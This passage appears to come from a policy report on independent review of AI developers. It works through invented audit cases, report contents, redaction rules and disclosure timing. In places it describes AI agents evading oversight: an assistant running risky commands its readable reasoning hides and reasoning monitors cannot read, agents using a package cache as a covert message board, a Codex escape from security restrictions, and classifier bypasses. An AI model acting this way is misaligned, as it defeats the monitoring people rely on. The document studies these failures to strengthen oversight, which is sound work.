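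Larkfield replies on 12 March with its licence, which allows it to use the model and does not require it to name the supplier publicly. It says the engineer who filled in the form thought "base model" meant the last version saved before the final stage of training. As with Composer 2, the developer's right to use the model does not determine whether it should have disclosed the model's name. Larkfield had to give the reviewers that name because its access agreement required a list of every earlier model.

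The panel finds that the omission was careless. The form explained the term clearly, but the training logs Larkfield handed over in the first week contained the supplier's name, which someone trying to hide it would probably have removed. The component is material because users of the supplier's model have reported that it sometimes recommends an obsolete encryption method, and the reviewers had not tested for this.

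On 26 March, the panel orders a corrected inventory and repeated tests. One member dissents and wants Larkfield to stop accepting new customers until the tests are complete. The others reply that the assistant has passed broad security tests and that nobody has seen the fault in it. Larkfield does not appeal.

The reviewers send the assistant 600 requests likely to trigger the fault and find no failures. By the rule of three described earlier, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 0.5% of such requests. Larkfield has corrected the inventory, so the reviewers give an unmodified opinion on it instead of the adverse one they had been ready to give. On 25 June, they return unannounced and confirm that the inventory still matches the deployed files.

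### A teacher model found after launch

Wexcombe, another invented company, launches a general-purpose assistant on 6 April 2027. Its inventory lists "none" under teacher models, and its reviewers have published a favourable opinion. Hospitals use the product to draft letters and check drug doses.

On 10 May, a former contractor tells the reviewers that a commercial chatbot wrote roughly 40% of the examples in the final stage of training. She provides invoices and messages, which the reviewers copy that day. The chatbot's maker has warned that the chatbot sometimes misplaces decimal points in children's doses. The reviewers put 400 questions about children's doses to Wexcombe's assistant, and 12 of the answers, or 3%, are dangerously wrong.

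The reviewers notify Wexcombe on 12 May without naming their source. Because a wrong dose could kill a child within days, the panel also proposes to suspend the assistant's answers to questions about children's doses, and gives Wexcombe 24 hours to object. Wexcombe offers no evidence that the answers are safe, so the suspension begins on 13 May. Hospitals can still use the assistant for letters.

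Wexcombe replies on 26 May, the last day allowed. It blames the contractor's employer, which had stated in writing that people wrote every example. That statement would suggest that Wexcombe didn't know, but in one of the copied messages, dated 9 February, its data manager asked the employer to remove the chatbot's name from its files before the review. Wexcombe's records show that the data manager changed the inventory entry from "unknown" to "none" the same afternoon. The panel sends Wexcombe this evidence and gives it until 2 June to respond. Wexcombe confirms the message is genuine.

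On 9 June, the panel finds concealment. It finds no evidence that the chief executive, who signed the inventory, knew about the teacher. But the manager was responsible for the inventory, so the company must answer for what he did. The panel imposes four consequences:

- The reviewers issue an adverse opinion on the original inventory, because the teacher influenced answers throughout the product.
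- They withdraw their favourable safety opinion and replace it with a disclaimer until they have tested the assistant again.
- Wexcombe keeps dose questions about children switched off until it passes those tests. Its agreement allows a final decision to last longer than the 30-day limit on emergency suspensions.
- The reviewers refer the case to the European Commission, since Wexcombe sells its model in the EU and must document where its training data came from.

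The Commission makes its own decision. It could ask for corrected documents under Article 93 and, if it found an intentional or negligent breach, impose a fine. Wexcombe's turnover is €200 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

Wexcombe appeals on 21 June, arguing that the adverse opinion and the restriction should both end because it has corrected the inventory and retrained the assistant. On 12 July, the appeal body lets the adverse opinion stand because hospitals relied on the false inventory when they bought the product, but it agrees that the corrected inventory deserves a separate opinion. It keeps the restriction because only Wexcombe has tested the retrained assistant.

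In August, the reviewers ask the retrained assistant 1,500 new questions about children's doses and find no dangerous errors, which puts the rate of such errors below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The panel lifts the restriction on 20 August. In November, the reviewers return unannounced and compare a random sample of new training files with the contractors' account records.

If the data manager had told his employer about the chatbot in February and Wexcombe had reported it within 10 days, the reviewers would have tested children's doses before any hospital used the product. Wexcombe would still have had to correct the inventory and retrain the assistant, but it would have avoided the adverse opinion and, very probably, the referral.

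## Publishing the findings

Customers, investors and regulators can act on a review only if they can read its findings and judge how far to trust them. Reviewers therefore need to publish more than a verdict, and the developer needs a way to protect real secrets without controlling what the reviewers conclude.

### What a report must contain

The first page should show what the reviewers asked, what they examined and what they could not. For Larkfield, the invented maker of a coding assistant, it might read as follows.

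| Item | Entry in Larkfield's report |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the classifier block 99% of malware requests, and has the assistant ever disabled its own logging? |
| Version | Assistant 4.2 with classifier 1.7, at the settings customers had on 12 February 2027 |
| Access refused | Reviewers asked for 3,000 random internal sessions. Larkfield offered 500 that its staff had chosen, because others contained customers' code |
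| Methods | 2,000 varied malware requests through protected accounts, and interviews with staff |
| Findings | 34 requests got past the classifier, and four produced harmful answers. Logging claim unassessed |
| Confidence | High that the 99% claim is false for requests like these |
| Conflicts of interest | One reviewer helped build the classifier and did not test it |
| Payment | A neutral fund paid the reviewers. Larkfield supplied $40,000 of computing |
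| Dissent | One reviewer considers four harmful answers too many for a public product |
| Redactions | Two passages, 140 words in total, one of which supports a finding |

Reviewers sometimes omit even the simplest of these details. In an online discussion of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR agreed that it would have been good to specify the version tested, gpt-5-thinking. The entry should cover safeguards too. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Readers of such a review cannot assume its results apply to the safeguards customers received.

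Stating the question precisely keeps readers from applying the findings too broadly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks or opportunities it concerns, and in which contexts the results apply. Without this information, someone could take Larkfield's result about an assistant that suggests code as evidence about one that runs commands.

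Conflict-of-interest disclosures should include offers that didn't lead to a deal. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may be a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but readers of its findings should know about the offer. Assessors should also disclose free computing in the same place as payment. In the Hugging Face report, METR states in the main text that it took no payment from OpenAI but discloses its free credits in a footnote.

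### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. As recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control.

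One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the original account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

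OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Reuters' sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check exactly what either company demanded. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. These terms are less suitable for an evaluator than for a caterer or software supplier, because an evaluator's job is to tell outsiders things they could not otherwise learn.

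Both answers also leave the companies with a lot of power. A new evaluator may well misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on the draft and would not need a right to block it. If OpenAI can remove any confidential fact from a report, it can control the report without having to approve the whole of it, since most of what evaluators learn inside a company is confidential.

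### How publication terms compare

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, with different publication rights, and put METR in the highest. OpenAI's agreements followed a month later. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. The table compares these terms with those of earlier reviews.

| Review | What the public receives | What the developer may do to the text | What reviewers may say about it |
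|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | One report on four developers | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information, or leave the project silently | METR mentioned only removals it considered highly relevant |
| OpenAI monitoring pilot, July to August 2026 | A broad summary | Redact sensitive information | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | A report on seven agreed questions | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important |
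| Anthropic's first tier, which includes SecureBio | A narrow review, if Anthropic approves it | Refuse publication | Not reported |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers, with METR in the third | The evaluator's own assessments | Require limited redactions | Whether the evaluator disagrees with a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Two reports | Request removal of confidential information, including evidence | How removals affect its conclusions |
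| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Its findings and the conditions of its access | Request removal of non-public information | Which of its access requests OpenAI refused |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | No detailed public terms | No detailed public terms |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for readers. METR can describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has much weaker terms because it needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights afterwards, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR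 Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, so whether SecureBio gets them depends on the company it is reviewing.

The monitoring pilot gave the public the least information. METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a summary. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they explained that the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring system fully transparent to the public. The reviewers also could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Instructions for evading a monitor should stay private, but it is hard to see whom this restriction protected. CNA reports that METR and Redwood expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

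Readers of the Hugging Face report can see many of the changes. The private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version because of intellectual property concerns. The reviewers paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and marked where OpenAI had removed part of an agent's name. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

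That statement still requires readers to trust the reviewers' judgment of what was important. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made a similar statement about the participating companies, although the companies had removed some interesting details that supported the report's main claims. Readers could reasonably have wanted those details.

METR and Redwood edited the Hugging Face report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but stood by their findings. Although there is no evidence that the edits misled anyone, changes in emphasis or tone are harder for readers to spot than a bracketed redaction. Developers should comment on drafts only to correct facts or request redactions, and put complaints about tone in a published reply.

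Developers have had more control when reviews were less formal. OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 evaluation before publication, and METR redacted some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato defended OpenAI's review as reasonable for a public document not meant to provide robust formal oversight. By that argument, OpenAI should have less control over its November assessments, which, according to ITPro, it presents as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

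Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and allow Apollo to explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Even so, the public may have to take a conclusion on trust if OpenAI removes the evidence.

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps office rumours out of the findings. It also lets OpenAI withhold an awkward fact by declining to attest to it, particularly if Apollo cannot access the logs that would prove it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

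### A proposed redaction rule

A developer and its reviewers could combine the best of these terms in a rule that they adopt before work starts.

1. **Permitted grounds.** The developer may request removal of trade secrets, private data, legally privileged advice, and details that would help someone attack a system or build a weapon. It must identify the exact words and explain the likely harm. An unfavourable finding is not a ground.
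2. **Smallest cut.** Reviewers first try to remove a figure or rewrite a sentence. They delete a whole passage only if nothing less would protect the secret.
3. **Time limits.** The developer has 10 working days from receiving the draft to make its requests. Redactions of trade secrets expire after a year unless the arbiter renews them. Private data and weapons information stay out permanently.
4. **Visible mark.** A bracket in the text gives the ground for each removal, its approximate length and whether the missing words support a conclusion.
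5. **Neutral arbiter.** Before the review starts, the two sides choose someone with no ties to either of them, who receives a fixed fee and rules on disputes within five working days.
6. **Unredacted copy.** The reviewers send the full text to the board committee responsible for safety and to any regulator entitled to see it.

The developer could delay publication by at most 15 working days, apart from the security cases described below. The grounds for delay are close to those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, with legal privilege added from Anthropic's terms. Privilege needs a limit, because a developer that expects lawsuits could send every awkward document to its lawyers and call it privileged. California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its four assessors. The arbiter should protect legal advice, but not a training log attached to an email to a lawyer.

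### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

Suppose Larkfield has found a way to compress part of its assistant's reasoning into numbers that people and monitors cannot read. The method makes the assistant much cheaper to run, and no competitor has it. The reviewers find that in 36 of 300 randomly chosen sessions, the assistant ran a risky command that its readable reasoning never mentioned. Larkfield asks them to remove the whole passage from the report, claiming it is a trade secret.

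The reviewers agree to remove the details of how the compression works and how much money it saves, but they keep this sentence: "In 36 of 300 sessions, the assistant ran a risky command that its readable reasoning never mentioned, and some of its reasoning is in a form that Larkfield's monitors cannot read." Larkfield objects that its rivals would learn what to look for even from this sentence.

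The arbiter asks what the sentence would let a rival do that it couldn't do already, and how removing the sentence would change a reader's view of the risk. A rival would learn that such a method exists but would still have to invent it. A bank that relies on Larkfield's monitors would learn that they miss some of the assistant's reasoning. The arbiter therefore keeps the sentence and approves the other cuts.

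Existing agreements might produce a different result. Under the Hugging Face terms, a developer could have removed the sentence because the information was not public, but the reviewers could have said that something important was missing. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the evidence, but Apollo could still explain how the removal affected its conclusion. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can redact certain details of model architecture, which might include a method like Larkfield's.

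Sometimes any description of the risk would give away the secret. If the risk could seriously harm people outside the company, the arbiter should allow the shortest description that lets them protect themselves. Otherwise, the report should give the conclusion and mark the missing evidence. Allowing this disclosure gives a developer that might lose a valuable secret more reason to withhold it from reviewers. The report would then show a refused request, which is worse than a well-handled redaction, but readers would still know that something is missing.

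### When to publish a security flaw

Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, because publishing immediately would help attackers and waiting indefinitely would let the maker leave the flaw unrepaired.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, the flaws let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate its user on other websites. The testers first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but when they combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI described the flaws publicly on 12 September. Reviewers should keep even apparently harmless flaws confidential until the developer has fixed them, because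 attackers may be able to combine them with other methods.

The monitoring pilot ended on 11 August 2026, and its public summary appeared 72 days later, on 22 October. One finding was a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The delay gave OpenAI time to fix the problem, but customers who didn't know about it had no reason to limit what Codex could do in the meantime.

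A review agreement could handle such cases as follows:

- The reviewers tell the developer about a flaw on the day they find it.
- If users can protect themselves, the reviewers publish a warning within a week, without the details an attacker would need.
- They publish the details once they have confirmed the repair, or after 90 days if the developer has not made one.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, they warn users at once.

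Some details should stay private even after a repair. The Canadian institute also recommends what UK AISI summarises as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as methods of defeating safeguards and test data on weapons or hacking. Criminals could misuse this material, and developers might collect it as training data, which would spoil later tests. A model could also learn from a published report how to evade its monitors.

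### Naming a supplier and hearing its reply

A finding about one company's product can damage another company that had no part in the review. In the Hugging Face report, METR names Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. The agents created directories in Artifactory's cache and used them as a message board, which required only the minimal permissions for installing packages.

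METR adds that, as it understands, Artifactory isn't explicitly meant to keep its users from communicating. A hurried reader might conclude that Artifactory is defective, or blame OpenAI for letting supposedly isolated agents share one copy of it. Artifactory's supplier could help settle this by explaining what separation the product offers and how customers should configure it.

Reviewers should name a supplier when readers need the name to protect themselves or to judge the finding. Other companies that run agents through Artifactory can check their own settings only if they know which program was involved. If the component had no bearing on the finding, naming its supplier would only cause embarrassment.

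Before publication, reviewers should send the supplier the passages about its component and give it 10 working days to reply, while the developer reviews the draft. They should leave out the developer's secrets and require the supplier to keep the passages confidential. The supplier may correct errors and add a reply of up to 300 words, but it may not veto the finding. If the component has an unrepaired security flaw, the supplier gets the same 90 days as the developer.

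A supplier's reply can also clear the developer. When Cursor was suspected of using Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 without permission, Moonshot said the use was authorised. Reviewers who find an undisclosed base model should ask its maker whether the use was authorised before publishing anything that implies theft.

### What reviewers leave out themselves

A redaction rule covers only what reviewers put in the draft. METR and Redwood's fear of deterring developers from inviting reviewers, described earlier, had already affected how they wrote the Hugging Face report.

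METR said it sometimes left an unflattering claim out of the *Frontier Risk Report* when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also said it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good editing, but it is unclear whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

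METR also let companies leave the project without public notice at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. By the time they were asked for that approval, each had received a private report on itself. Suppose 10 developers join such a project, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four leave after reading their private reports. The published report would cover eight developers, and only 25% would have serious problems, compared with 40% of those that joined. Reviewers can prevent this by announcing the participants at the start and reporting every withdrawal.

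METR deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, which readers could not otherwise have known about. But readers can't tell from a general admission which sentences the pressures affected. Reviewers should keep a list of every critical claim they removed after the first full draft, with the reason, and show it to the arbiter along with the favourable claims they kept. If the arbiter finds that they demanded stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, the reviewers should restore the removed claims or explain the difference in the report.
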